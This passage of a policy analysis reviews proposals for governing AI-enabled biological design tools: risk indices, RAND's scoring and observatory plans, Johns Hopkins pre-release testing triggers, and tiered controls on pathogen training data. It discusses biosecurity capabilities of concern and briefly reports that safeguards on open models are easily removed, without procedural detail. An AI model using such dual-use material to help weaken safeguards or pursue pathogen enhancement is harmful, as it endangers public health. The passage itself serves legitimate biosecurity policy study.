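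The index's most quoted result depends partly on how it counts availability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that 61.5% of the tools "classified as potentially dangerous" were fully open source. This doesn't show that the most dangerous abilities tend to be in open tools, because being open helped put tools in that group. Suppose 20 tools had exactly the same capabilities, ten open and ten closed, and only the open ones scored high enough for Red. Every Red tool would be open, although openness had nothing to do with capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this problem by mentioning accessibility when it describes the group.

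Comparing the 82.5% and 61.5% figures doesn't show whether capability and openness are related, because the first counts tools with any open component and the second counts only fully open tools. A researcher would have to use the capability ratings alone and compare the share of fully open tools at each level. Whatever the answer, eight tools that the assessors considered both capable and accessible were already fully open at the time of the assessment, so any later access control on them would reach only new users and new versions.

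### Rating tools without running them

Webster and colleagues deliberately worked from published descriptions of the tools instead of running them. In a blog post, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that risk assessments based on the literature and on consultation with stakeholders are an effective and feasible alternative to the evaluations that companies use on leading language models. Those evaluations are either automated tests with measurable scores or red-teaming by people with different levels of expertise.

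Halstead reached a similar view in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an article for the Centre for the Governance of AI. He thought red-teaming was less practical and less safe for biological tools than for chatbots, and he wanted governments to run regular literature-based assessments. An expert can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but checking a biological design often takes a laboratory, and testing a hazardous design there would mean making the hazard. Melissa Hopkins pointed out that even a test run only on a computer can produce information that nobody should publish.

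Reading the papers also takes far less time than testing the tools. The 57 tools have different inputs, outputs and software, so testing them would require close to 57 separate test designs, and few assessors are expert in all eight categories. A reviewer who relies on papers can include tools whose owners would never let an outsider run them.

The method's weakness is that assessors depend on what developers chose to measure and report. A team that built a tool for gene therapy will have tested it on gene therapy. If the tool also has a harmful use that the team never thought of, the paper won't mention it, and assessors can only infer it from the training data and design. Assessors are also likely to overestimate what some tools can do, because developers have reason to present their results favorably, and a model that does well on a standard benchmark may do badly on the unusual task a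 misuser would care about. Tools with thin documentation are the hardest to rate.

These errors matter less while the colors are used only to choose tools for testing. A proper examination would correct a wrongly Red rating, though it would take up some of the testers' time. A wrongly Green rating is a bigger problem because "no immediate action required" means that nobody is likely to go back and check the tool. Half of the assessed tools are Green. Testing a handful of them along with the Red ones would give some idea of how often the literature is misleading. If the colors determined access, both kinds of error would affect users directly, and the developer of a wrongly Red tool would have good reason to demand a test before accepting the restriction.

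The ratings can also go out of date. Zakaria mentioned a recent experiment in which researchers used generative models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked when made in the lab. Such a result can show that a type of tool is more mature than earlier papers on it suggested, even if the model hasn't changed. RAND now describes existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive". Many of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the assessors studied them, so a rating from 2025 may already understate what users have learned to do with a tool.

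Assessing tools one at a time misses the risks of combining them with other systems. Zakaria warned that the risk changes when someone connects a biological design tool to a general-purpose AI that can plan and reason, or builds it into an agent that repeats the cycle of design and improvement automatically. Difficult tools are hard for novices to use partly because running them takes expertise, and a capable AI assistant could supply some of it. An assessor who read only the tool's own paper would not learn about this change in risk.

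### The unnamed tools

Webster and colleagues do not disclose which 57 tools they assessed, so the public cannot tell which 13 are Red. Manlangit and colleagues read this as a deliberate precaution against an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. A public list of the most worrying tools, more than half of them free to download, would save a malicious reader a lot of searching. Manlangit and colleagues likewise withheld the data files from their own study that link particular tools to risks.

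The precaution works better against people with little training, who could not easily repeat the search and would gain the most from a ready-made list. Most of the tools came from published papers, so a well-funded group with its own biologists could repeat much of the search and assess the tools itself.

Their study also gives some idea of how secrecy hinders researchers. They wanted to know which laws cover the protein engineering tools that the index had flagged, but without the names they had to build a substitute list from an Epoch AI database. The database held 361 protein engineering models, and they linked 103 of these to a country through the affiliation of each paper's corresponding author. Of those, 42 were American and 11 were British. The study left out several influential protein models because the database classifies them as "general purpose", and at least one other widely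 used tool was missing from the database. Manlangit and colleagues acknowledge that their list is only a proxy for the real one.

The same secrecy makes the ratings hard to check. A biologist who thinks the assessors misread a paper cannot object without knowing which papers they read or what color they gave the tool. Secrecy also limits what a Red rating can achieve, because universities, journals and funders cannot act on a tool if they don't know which one it is. The assessors could partly fix this by privately telling developers how their tools were rated, and by giving the list to governments and a few independent reviewers who agree not to publish it. Other developers would still not know how tools like theirs were rated, and would have to judge the risk themselves.

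## RAND's risk-scoring tool and Risk Index Observatory

The Global Risk Index gives each tool one color, regardless of who uses it. RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (Williams et al., February 2026) describes a method whose result also depends on the user. To score the use of AI to change a virus, an assessor rates how severe the change would be, for any of five broad viral functions, and what a particular actor could achieve, given that actor's skill, resources and help from AI.

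The method covers viruses only, so it is narrower than NTI's list of misuse scenarios, which includes toxins and small molecules.

### One tool, many scores

Each score applies to one change and one kind of actor, so a biological AI tool can have several scores. A genome model might help with changes to several viral functions, and a beginner and a trained team would get different ratings for each. With five functions and three kinds of actor, one model could have 15 scores. Anyone using them to decide on a release would need a rule for reducing them to one, and the obvious rule is to use the worst score.

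On an invented scale, an assessor rates severity from 1 to 5, rates what the actor could achieve from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two ratings. In this example, the change has a severity of 4.

| Invented actor | Could achieve without AI | Could achieve with AI | Score without AI | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Trained biologist with little money | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
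| Well-funded group | 4 | 5 | 16 | 20 |

AI help doubles the score for the beginner and the biologist and raises the well-funded group's score by a quarter, though the group still scores highest in both columns. Readers concerned with the total score will focus on the group, while those concerned with what AI adds will focus on the biologist. Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed with Qureshi and colleagues over the same question, and rating actors separately at least gives both sides the number they care about.

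The rule for combining ratings also affects how cases rank. On the same invented scale, multiplying the ratings gives 10 for a change of severity 5 by an actor rated 2, and 12 for a change of severity 3 by an actor rated 4. Adding them gives 7 for both. Multiplying also assumes that a rating of 4 means twice as much as a rating of 2, which nobody can establish for a judgment about viruses.

Such a score can help a developer decide how carefully to guard a tool, but the developer needs something else to decide which applicants to trust. The actor rating measures ability, whereas NTI's checks assess legitimacy, in practice partly from publications and a scientific job. An experienced virologist would therefore get one of the highest actor ratings and also pass NTI's checks most easily. The actors in the score have to be hypothetical misusers rather than the people asking for the tool.

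### Scores without thresholds

Williams and colleagues do not set the scores that should trigger action. Those thresholds still have to come from evidence or expert consensus.

The choice of threshold would decide most cases. In the invented table, a threshold of 7 would flag the tool because of the beginner, who crosses it only with AI help, while the other two actors are already above it without AI. A threshold of 15 would flag the tool because of the biologist, and one of 18 because of the well-funded group. Choosing among them means deciding whose misuse a release rule should prevent, which the ratings do not determine.

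Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that an AI model might motivate someone or help with the technical work, and that the risk is very hard to test from beginning to end. Her team relies on what she calls "snapshots" of particular abilities. A snapshot can support a rating of what an actor could do at one stage, but it cannot show that harm becomes likely at a score of 15 rather than 12.

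The thresholds will probably rest on expert consensus at first. RAND has some experience with this. Williams's publications include a 2025 Delphi study on the theoretical limits of AI-enabled pathogen design. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The method is good at finding where experts agree, but a panel of virologists might still settle on different thresholds from a panel of intelligence analysts, and a government that adopted one panel's thresholds would have to explain why it chose that panel.

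### Four routes to a redline

A redline is a threshold that triggers a consequence, such as a ban on openly releasing any tool that scores above it. Williams and colleagues list four ways to turn thresholds into redlines: agency guidance, executive action, legislation and conditions on funding.

Agency guidance is probably the quickest option, and an agency can revise it as tools change, but developers can usually ignore it. An executive order can bind federal agencies and sometimes companies, but a later president can revoke it, as happened to Biden's 2023 order. Legislation lasts longer but is slower to pass, and a legislature that wrote a specific score into a statute would find it awkward to correct.

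Funding conditions suit biological AI tools better than chatbots, because many of these tools come from university groups that depend on grants. A funder could require a score before release and refuse further money to a laboratory that published a tool scoring above a set limit. The conditions would not affect companies with private investors or laboratories that depend on funders in other countries.

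RAND has already proposed criteria of this kind for laboratory research. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (September 2026) recommends that federal agencies adopt defined criteria for judging dangerous gain-of-function research, which is work that makes a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. The criteria should be objective enough to support reviews by both experts and AI. Agencies could use them to apply two existing federal policies that attach funding bans and review requirements to such research. However, the July 2026 policy exempts most purely computational work, so an agency that wanted to use the risk score for AI tools would first have to extend the policy or write another one.

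### The Risk Index Observatory

RAND is also planning a version of the Global Risk Index that would keep assessing AI tools as developers release them. Zakaria presented the Risk Index Observatory in January 2026, and the project's entry on RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page is dated 1 June.

RAND describes a pipeline that would eventually begin with automated web searches for new tools. A language model specialized in the subject would do a first screening based on each tool's technical description and help choose which tools go to experts. The experts would assess each tool's capabilities, how easy it is to get and how someone might misuse it. RAND would use the results to identify tools, sectors and regions that deserve closer scrutiny, and to give governments early warning.

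Automation would reduce the searching needed for the index but would help less with the judgment. Webster and colleagues gave full ratings to only about one in twenty of the tools they found, and the language model would have to make most of that cut. Suppose the searches found 500 new tools in a year, 20 of them deserving real concern, and the experts had time to review 50. A model that recognized 90% of the hazardous tools would send 18 of them to the experts and discard two, along with 448 harmless ones. Spot checks would not help much, because a random sample of ten discarded tools would include a hazardous one less than 5% of the time. The Observatory's managers would do better to set the model to pass on many more tools than need review and spend more on experts.

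RAND's description sets no limit on how many hazardous tools the model may miss. Like the index, the model would also rely on developers' own descriptions.

RAND plans to give the public a website with high-level summaries and charts, and to keep the detailed dashboards and assessments for "trusted government audiences". This is more useful than publishing 13 Red ratings without naming the tools, because an official who knows which tool is at issue can contact the laboratory that made it. RAND does not specify which governments count as trusted. The developer of a worrying tool may well work in a country whose government cannot see the assessment, and officials elsewhere who can see it would then have to decide whether to warn a foreign laboratory.

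Journals, universities and most funders would also see only the summaries, although they often have more influence over a developer than a government does. Zakaria's slides mention briefings for industry and researchers as well as governments. It is unclear how specific those briefings would be, and one that named no tools would give a funder little more information than the index.

### A calculator for developers

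The Observatory's other part is a risk calculator for developers of biological AI tools. A developer would enter the model's characteristics and how they plan to release it, and the calculator would return a calibrated self-assessment of risk. It would also refer the developer to voluntary safeguards and risk-management guidance.

The calculator's most useful feature may be that developers enter their release plans, which avoids the index's problem of rating a tool by how available it already is. A university group that had just trained a model could enter API access as its plan, then full release, and compare the two results before doing either.

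A calculator would also help with the vagueness of NTI's levels, since two developers who entered the same facts would get the same answer. But they could still disagree about the facts. If the form asked whether a model can propose working molecules unlike those in nature, a cautious developer might answer yes after one successful experiment, while another might wait for ten.

A weather forecaster is "calibrated" if it rains on about 30% of the days she gave a 30% chance, and she can check this against years of weather records. Nobody has a comparable record of biological tools being misused. The calculator's makers can presumably calibrate it only against expert ratings, such as those for the 57 tools in the index. If so, its results will share the experts' mistakes.

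RAND adds that the calculator will not be a safety certificate. The disclaimer is sensible, because RAND would not be checking what developers entered, but it leaves open whether a funder or journal should accept a result as evidence of anything. RAND has not announced any link between the calculator's results and an access tier, so a developer with a worrying result would have to look elsewhere, perhaps in NTI's framework, for the checks that should follow.

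Neither the Observatory nor the calculator seems to have launched. RAND's project page still described both in the future tense in late August 2026, and no public website or calculator had appeared by early December.

### What RAND recommends on access

The two scoring projects do not determine who should get a tool. RAND's papers on reducing risk come closer to that question. Those papers appeared over about a year, and managed access is more prominent in the later ones.

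*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, September 2025) gathers safeguards that others had proposed and ranks them by feasibility and likely impact. The abstract of the 2026 journal version lists the seven strategies they favored. Several concern the AI model itself. Developers could make a model unlearn dangerous information, filter a biological design tool's inputs and outputs, or pay people who find safety flaws. Others are measures outside the model, such as enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment, watching for outbreaks, and screening a design's records before anyone makes the DNA.

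None of the seven is an access tier, but filtering is dependable only on a hosted model, so a developer who relies on it has in effect chosen API access. Unlearning is more useful for a model the developer intends to release because it changes the weights, although a user with suitable data may be able to retrain the model.

RAND and Helena, a nonprofit, then held two workshops in Washington. In January 2026, 22 participants from AI research, industry, biosecurity and ethics worked in small teams on safeguards for different stages of the path to harm. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), published in May, gives the results, including preliminary plans and who would be responsible for what. On 7 May, 15 policy specialists met to develop those ideas into fuller plans, with measures of success, resources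 and likely obstacles, according to RAND's proceedings of the second workshop, which have the same title. RAND's summaries of the two workshops describe a range of safeguards and do not mention access tiers.

By August RAND had made managed access a prominent part of its strategy. Three of the nine safeguards in its report that month restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include managed access programs and platforms for sensitive AI systems, and safeguards for open-source models. Another extends screening of biological materials and their buyers. Three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, rapid response and the ability to trace an attack to its source. The other two cover monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs between companies and governments.

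Guerra would like open-source models to have safeguards that resist tampering, but thinks it unclear whether anyone will achieve them. Her team tested several openly released general-purpose models and found that they were nearly as capable as the leading hosted ones, and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. These were chatbot-style models, not biological design tools, but the same difficulty applies to any tool whose weights are public. If tamper-resistant safeguards fail, preventing misuse will depend more on managed access.

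When the report came out, Guerra was more specific about access in an interview for Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. She was less worried about drug companies' tools and data, which are mostly proprietary, than about open ones, including those from universities. She wanted governments and others to keep building large collections of biological data, with "tiered systems of access" to reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. This is the closest RAND has come to recommending tiers. She did not say how many tiers there should be, how datasets would be assigned to them, or how to recognize a legitimate scientist, and she was talking about data, not finished tools. RAND's public summaries of the August report do not define tiers either. RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a webinar published in December, still presented the August strategy.

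RAND's own analysis also suggests limits to what access tiers could achieve. In takeaways reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND distinguishes individuals with few resources, whom a blocked download or a refused order might stop, from states and other well-resourced groups, which "might be immune to access controls". If Moulange and colleagues are right that such groups will be the first to misuse biological design tools, tiers would be least effective against the most likely misusers at present. The case for tiers is stronger if AI assistants make difficult tools usable by people with less training, a possibility that RAND is studying, because an identity check might stop those people.

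Another RAND proposal, *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), would have design software record how a user arrived at a sequence. The user's hardware would cryptographically sign the entries, and each would be linked to the one before it, so altering an old entry would break the chain. A company asked to make the DNA could then inspect the record. This could restore some of the oversight of users that a developer gives up in a full release.

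Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature and expect the obstacles to be institutional. Nobody yet runs the shared infrastructure, the requirement would burden some researchers more than others, and few organizations have staff who could read the records and act on them. Berke and colleagues suggest that DNA companies start with a voluntary pilot. An honest user of a small laboratory's homemade tool might have no record to show, and a company that treated a missing record as suspicious would turn away the kind of scientist NTI worries about excluding.

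## Johns Hopkins on capabilities of concern and testing before release

Williams and colleagues want thresholds for their risk scores but leave others to set them. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security have worked on the earlier question of when a government should make developers test a biological AI tool before releasing it. They set out an answer in August 2024 and revised it over the next 16 months, in journal articles, comments to federal agencies and testimony to Congress. Many of the same people wrote these documents. The biggest change was to the role of computing power.

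### The case for mandatory rules

In *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance*, published in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) argued that national governments should require an evaluation of the most advanced biological AI tools before release. Many protein designers had already promised to evaluate their own tools in a community statement called Responsible AI x Biodesign. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed the promise but doubted that it would be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and nobody had a standard way to assess the risk. They pointed out that scientists do not rely on voluntary promises alone to protect research participants or to handle live Ebola virus safely.

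Bloomfield and colleagues thought the tools of 2024 might not be able to contribute much to making a pandemic pathogen, partly because good data on pathogens were scarce. But scientists could already produce such data and would probably soon produce more at lower cost, so Bloomfield and colleagues wanted oversight in place before then. They also wanted it to cover private companies, and cited as a precedent the Food and Drug Administration, which requires ethical standards in any human trial that supports a drug application, whether or not the government paid for the trial.

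Some scientists would rather put the checks at the companies that make DNA, since a design on a computer can't hurt anyone by itself. Bloomfield and colleagues support compulsory screening of DNA orders, which no country required when they wrote. They expect that some dangerous orders would still get through, so they also want checks on the design tools.

### Which tools need a test

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed testing two kinds of tools. The first kind is trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations. The second kind is trained with less computing but on especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new data on viruses that could cause pandemics.

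The figure of 10^26 was a poor choice of example. It was the general threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, which set a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models. Even the largest ESM3 model used only about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the higher threshold. The computing test would probably have covered no biological AI tool then in existence, leaving only the data test to identify them.

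The Center lowered the figure and added another way to qualify when it answered a request for advice from the US AI Safety Institute, the federal office that was then developing tests for advanced AI. In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), its staff named three kinds of tool that should face scrutiny:

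- tools whose developers claim a capability of concern, meaning an ability serious enough to justify a test;
- tools trained on highly sensitive biological data;
- tools trained with more than 10^23 operations.

Any one of these would be enough. The Center kept a computing threshold because the largest models are generally the most capable, but it advised against relying on computing alone, since a smaller model trained on sensitive data could also have a capability of concern. It also expected the right threshold to change as chips and algorithms improved.

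Four invented tools show what the change does.

| Invented tool | Operations | Sensitive data? | Developer claims a capability of concern? | Rule of August 2024 | Rule of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General protein model | 5 × 10^23 | No | No | No test | Test |
| Small tool trained on new pathogen data | 10^21 | Yes | No | Test, if above an unstated lower limit | Test |
| Small tool with a worrying result in its paper | 10^21 | No | Yes | No test | Test |
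| The same small tool, with that result left out | 10^21 | No | No | No test | No test |

The last two tools differ only in what the developer wrote. An official can apply a trigger based on claims just by reading the paper, but such a trigger gives developers who want to avoid testing a reason to claim less. Elsewhere in the response, the Center extends scrutiny to tools that someone would expect to have a capability of concern. That might cover the last tool, though the Center does not specify whose expectation would count.

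By December 2025, the proposal no longer included a computing figure. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, define the narrow set of biological AI tools that pose risks to society. CAISI would review its definitions at least every six months. An agency can revise a definition much faster than Congress can amend a statute, which is a good reason to leave the number out of the law. But a laboratory planning a model today could not tell whether the model would need testing.

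A tool's intended use does not decide how it is treated in any of these documents, so a good purpose exempts nobody. The same ability can make a vaccine tool both useful and hazardous, and the Center thinks one set of measurements can often assess both its usefulness and its hazard. Purpose still matters indirectly, because the developer of a vaccine design tool will probably publish claims about it that amount to a capability of concern. Pannu raised a similar problem with federal laboratory safety rules, which assume that a researcher chose each genetic change deliberately, whereas a generative model can propose changes that nobody had in mind.

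### What the tests look for

The Center's lists of capabilities of concern mostly cover helping to make pathogens that spread more easily or overcome immunity, and predicting how a disease would spread. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues based the list in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (May 2025) on the categories that the US government already used to oversee risky laboratory research. They offered the capabilities as examples, and thought developers had fully achieved and validated only one of them.

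Regulators have often worked from lists of dangerous pathogens, but Pannu and colleagues reject such lists for testing AI. They argue that biologists increasingly use parts of organisms to confer new traits, and that a tool might help to design something that is on no list. They also worry that a list makes people less watchful. They still think lists are useful for controlling access to whole organisms, and a list is easy to follow because a laboratory either has a listed organism or does not. Their own approach relies on capabilities, which are only general descriptions. Someone has to turn each one into a task that a particular kind of model can attempt, and Pannu and colleagues leave most of that work to governments and developers.

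Johns Hopkins would test first for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic in people, or its equivalent in animals or plants. A contagious disease can keep spreading, whereas Johns Hopkins regards the harm from a toxin or a noncontagious pathogen as self-limited, even when it is severe. It acknowledges that this priority differs from ordinary laboratory safety, which focuses more on smaller, more common accidents. The priority also differs from NTI's list of scenarios, which gives toxins no lower priority than viruses. A toxin design tool could therefore reach a high level in NTI's framework but wait a long time for testing under the Johns Hopkins proposal.

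### After a positive result

In the *Science* article, officials would use the test results to decide whether to limit access to a tool or require its makers to offer it only through an API. They would presume openness unless the results justified restriction. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted officials to decide in advance how much improvement in a capability would count as meaningful. Pannu and colleagues also asked for thresholds set beforehand, each tied to a precaution that developers would disclose before training a model. Nobody at the Center has proposed an actual threshold for a biological AI tool.

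The December 2024 response is the most definite about weights. In it, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants government guidelines that prevent developers from openly publishing the code, data or weights of a tool that shows a capability of concern, or that someone could readily modify to show one.

The history of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, shows why modification is a concern. Its makers, three of whom co-wrote the *Science* article, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, then published the weights. Within weeks, other scientists had adapted the model to work with viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were harmless, but leaving out the genomes no longer limited what the model could learn.

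The number of tools the guideline would cover depends on what "readily" means. Bloomfield and colleagues noted that adapting an open model is often much cheaper than training a large one from scratch, and a general genome model is a convenient starting point for many kinds of work. On a strict reading, the guideline could cover many of the foundation models that biologists now download freely. The Center presumably intends a narrower reading, since it expects the vast majority of tools to be unaffected, but it doesn't specify how much effort or money would make a modification too difficult to count.

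None of these documents defines tiers of access. The Center refers to the range of access options in Carter and colleagues' 2024 paper and describes user checks ranging from simple registration to strict authentication. It would choose among these for each tool by weighing the tool's risks and benefits and considering what different users need. Pannu's testimony cites a National Academies workshop that recommended "tiered oversight", but its tiers were further assessment for high-risk research and open sharing for the rest. Researchers at the Center have defined more detailed tiers only for training data, in the Biosecurity Data Levels.

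For the tools themselves, the Center draws one line, between open and restricted release. A developer whose model showed a capability of concern would know not to post the weights, but would not know whether a doctoral student in another country could have a copy. NTI's user checks could fill that gap. Under the Center's approach, a developer might also have to stop deployment altogether if misuse of its tool could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic. NTI's table leaves out this outcome, and the Center does not want it to be the usual response.

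### What the government would have to build

The proposal needs tests that are still unfinished, so the December 2024 response consists largely of requests. The main one is for a standard evaluation suite that developers could use to test for capabilities of concern without inventing their own tests. The suite would need different tests for different classes of tool. The Center would first use literature reviews, like those behind the Global Risk Index, to identify the tools that need testing.

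Where possible, the Center would reuse the benchmarks that developers already run to show how good their models are. ESM3's developers did this when they scored two versions of the model against existing laboratory measurements. The version trained without sequences related to viruses of concern did worse on viral proteins, but not unduly worse on other proteins. A public collection of 217 datasets already supplies the measurements for such comparisons, so they are easy to repeat.

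When a reused benchmark measures both how useful a model is and how hazardous it is, an official cannot tell from a high score what to do. The Center accepts this and calls for a separate decision on who may use such a model and how. The suite would therefore only identify the tools that need this hard decision. Reused benchmarks would also miss abilities that have no peaceful purpose, since developers have no reason to measure them, and the Center concedes that some tests would have to be new.

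The Center also asked for methods to check that precautions work. The evidence on leaving sensitive data out of training is mixed. The ESM3 comparison suggests that it weakens a model in the intended areas. But when researchers removed broad categories of protein shapes from the training data of OpenFold, a structure prediction model, its performance on those shapes hardly changed. If a model can still perform well on what was left out, leaving data out may give its makers false confidence.

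Johns Hopkins also requested tools that detect sensitive data in a training set. Officials could use them to check a developer's statement that it excluded such data. Without them, the data trigger depends on the developer's word almost as much as the claims trigger does.

The Center asked the US institute and its counterparts abroad to write weight-sharing policies specifically for biological AI tools. It expected that in the near to medium term only a very small number of these tools would increase the risk of a pandemic if their weights became widely available.

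In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) repeated the request for an evaluation suite to the Trump administration, with more emphasis on how industry would benefit. They agreed that the government should avoid excessive regulation. They argued that if it only told companies to guard against biological risks, nervous companies might run dozens of expensive tests, whereas a short official list would show them which tests mattered. They compared such a list to government guidance on DNA synthesis screening, which had helped companies narrow their efforts.

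### Who would test and who would decide

The *Science* article gives the government the most power. A federal agency, which Bloomfield and colleagues do not name, would require independent evaluation of a narrow class of tools and could impose safety measures before release. The AI Safety Institute would help design the tests. Developers could still assess their own tools, but those assessments would not be final.

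In December 2024 the Center doubted that the government could evaluate every model and suggested that outside firms do much of the testing. Federal grants could set aside money for this, since many developers are academics with small budgets. The Center also thought developers would need pressure from funders or regulators, because they gain little from a test and may fear the stigma of a bad result. The AI Safety Institute would publish guidance for the testing firms, and firms would count as trustworthy if they said they followed it, although the institute would not check. That is a weak guarantee for a test that might determine whether a hazardous model is released. The Center preferred an approval scheme if the institute had the power to run one, and in March 2025 Hopkins and colleagues suggested that the institute certify evaluators.

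Pannu's testimony proposes that CAISI define the capabilities and develop the tests, and that the results inform standards for reducing risk. Those standards might forbid developers to disclose the code or weights of a future model that could design many kinds of working viruses. Pannu does not specify which agency would enforce the standards, so the *Science* article is still the clearest statement of who could stop a release.

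The Center also wants some decisions made before a model is trained. A committee of biosecurity and AI experts, together with the funder, would review a proposal for a new model, as some institutions already do for dangerous pathogen research. It could ask for precautions or refuse approval, which would spare a laboratory the cost of training a model it could never release. The reviewers would have to guess what the model could do. The existing reviews also bind only federally funded researchers, so the Center wanted to extend the system to private developers. Federal policy has since moved the other way, with the July 2026 exemption for most purely computational work.

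### Small tools and foreign tools

Like NTI, the Center recognizes that a computing threshold can miss small specialized tools, and it wrote in December 2024 that the tools with the greatest potential for harm might not be the leading models. It therefore adds the triggers for data and claims. These catch a small tool trained on rare data, or one whose makers publish what it can do, but they miss the last tool in the table above. There may be many like it, because the Center counts hundreds, possibly thousands, of public biological AI tools, many from groups with little awareness of biosecurity.

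A national law would also miss some tools because of where their developers work. Bloomfield and colleagues found that 58% of 59 publications on biological models had at least one author based in the United States. Among the 20 models that took the most computing to train, 18 had a US-based author. If one such author is enough for an American law to apply, the law would cover most of the largest models but a smaller share of the rest, where a computing threshold is least useful. Bloomfield and colleagues would start in the United States without waiting for international agreement, then seek common standards. They think countries with the most advanced AI should put effective evaluation ahead of uniformity if they have to choose.

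### Testing without reliable tests

Ouagrham-Gormley, the biodefense scholar who doubts that AI makes weapons easy to build, also argued in 2024 that regulators "absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" before they regulate biological models, according to Axios. The Center's own researchers have since provided evidence for her argument. Pannu and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. That December, Pannu told Congress that experts still had no comprehensive shared view of which capabilities matter or how to test for them.

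Methods developed to test chatbots are not much help with biological AI tools. Evaluators often give a chatbot a bank of questions, but a model that produces protein sequences cannot answer questions. They also run trials comparing people who have a chatbot with people who have only the internet. The Center thinks these trials suit biological AI tools poorly because they measure easier access to existing information, while the main worry is that a tool will generate new information.

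A test for hazardous designs can itself create a hazard, and other governments might mistake an official test for weapons research. The Center would therefore use proxies, which are similar tasks involving harmless microbes. It would also keep detailed results private. A proxy is informative only if a model's performance on it predicts performance on the dangerous task. Evaluators cannot check this directly without attempting the dangerous task, so they would have to use general biological knowledge to judge whether the proxy is valid.

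Like Zakaria, the Center wants evaluators to consider tools in combination, including with chatbots and automated laboratories. A set of 300 tools has 44,850 possible pairs, not counting larger groups. The Center recognizes the burden of evaluating combinations and asks for research into which ones matter.

Pannu and colleagues have a good reply to the general complaint that understanding should come first. Testing a tool doesn't commit anyone to restricting it, and biosecurity experts would learn something important if tests showed that nearly all biological AI tools lack these capabilities. On this view, Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is a reason to test. The reply supports funding tests and asking developers of the most advanced tools to run them.

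This argument is less convincing as a defense of the power to block a release, because a bad test could lead an official to restrict a harmless tool. The presumption of openness makes that mistake less likely, but it also makes it more likely that a tool whose hazard the test missed would be released with its weights, which the agency could not recall. Bloomfield and colleagues expected the tools of 2024 to pass, so neither mistake would have mattered much at first. Developers and officials could have used that period to find out how good the tests were. This is a reason to start testing before the tests are reliable, as long as early results count for little.

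## Biosecurity Data Levels from Johns Hopkins and partner researchers

Evaluators can test a model only after someone has trained it, and by then its makers may already have posted the weights. In February 2026 several of the Johns Hopkins researchers joined colleagues at Stanford, Oxford, RAND and elsewhere to propose an earlier control, on training data. *Science* published the short version on 5 February as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The co-authors include Toby Webster, who led the Global Risk Index, and Allison Berke, who led the audit-trail proposal, so this is partly a RAND proposal.

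Bloomfield and colleagues start from the premise that a model's capabilities depend closely on its training data. If so, restricting a small class of new data would stop some models from ever gaining a capability of concern. Controlling data is also practical, because computing power and programming skill are now easy to get, while finding out what a virus does takes a laboratory, money and expertise. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post on a National Academies report, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

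Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins gave another reason in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Academics build on one another's open models, so she thought that trying to secure the models would probably fail. Controlling a small part of the data would let most models stay open.

The idea of controlling data has wider support than the details of the framework. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework itself, but Bloomfield and colleagues claim only that they backed data controls in general.

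### The five levels

Bloomfield and colleagues expect data at each Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) to contribute more to capabilities of concern than data at the level below. The name resembles that of the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle live pathogens, but the numbers don't correspond, so work in a biosafety level 3 laboratory doesn't necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

| Level | General kind of data | Access control | Main security measures added |
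|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behavior |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden watermarks |
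| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use | Secure research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with worse traits than known natural forms, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening | Facial recognition, fuller records of where data came from |

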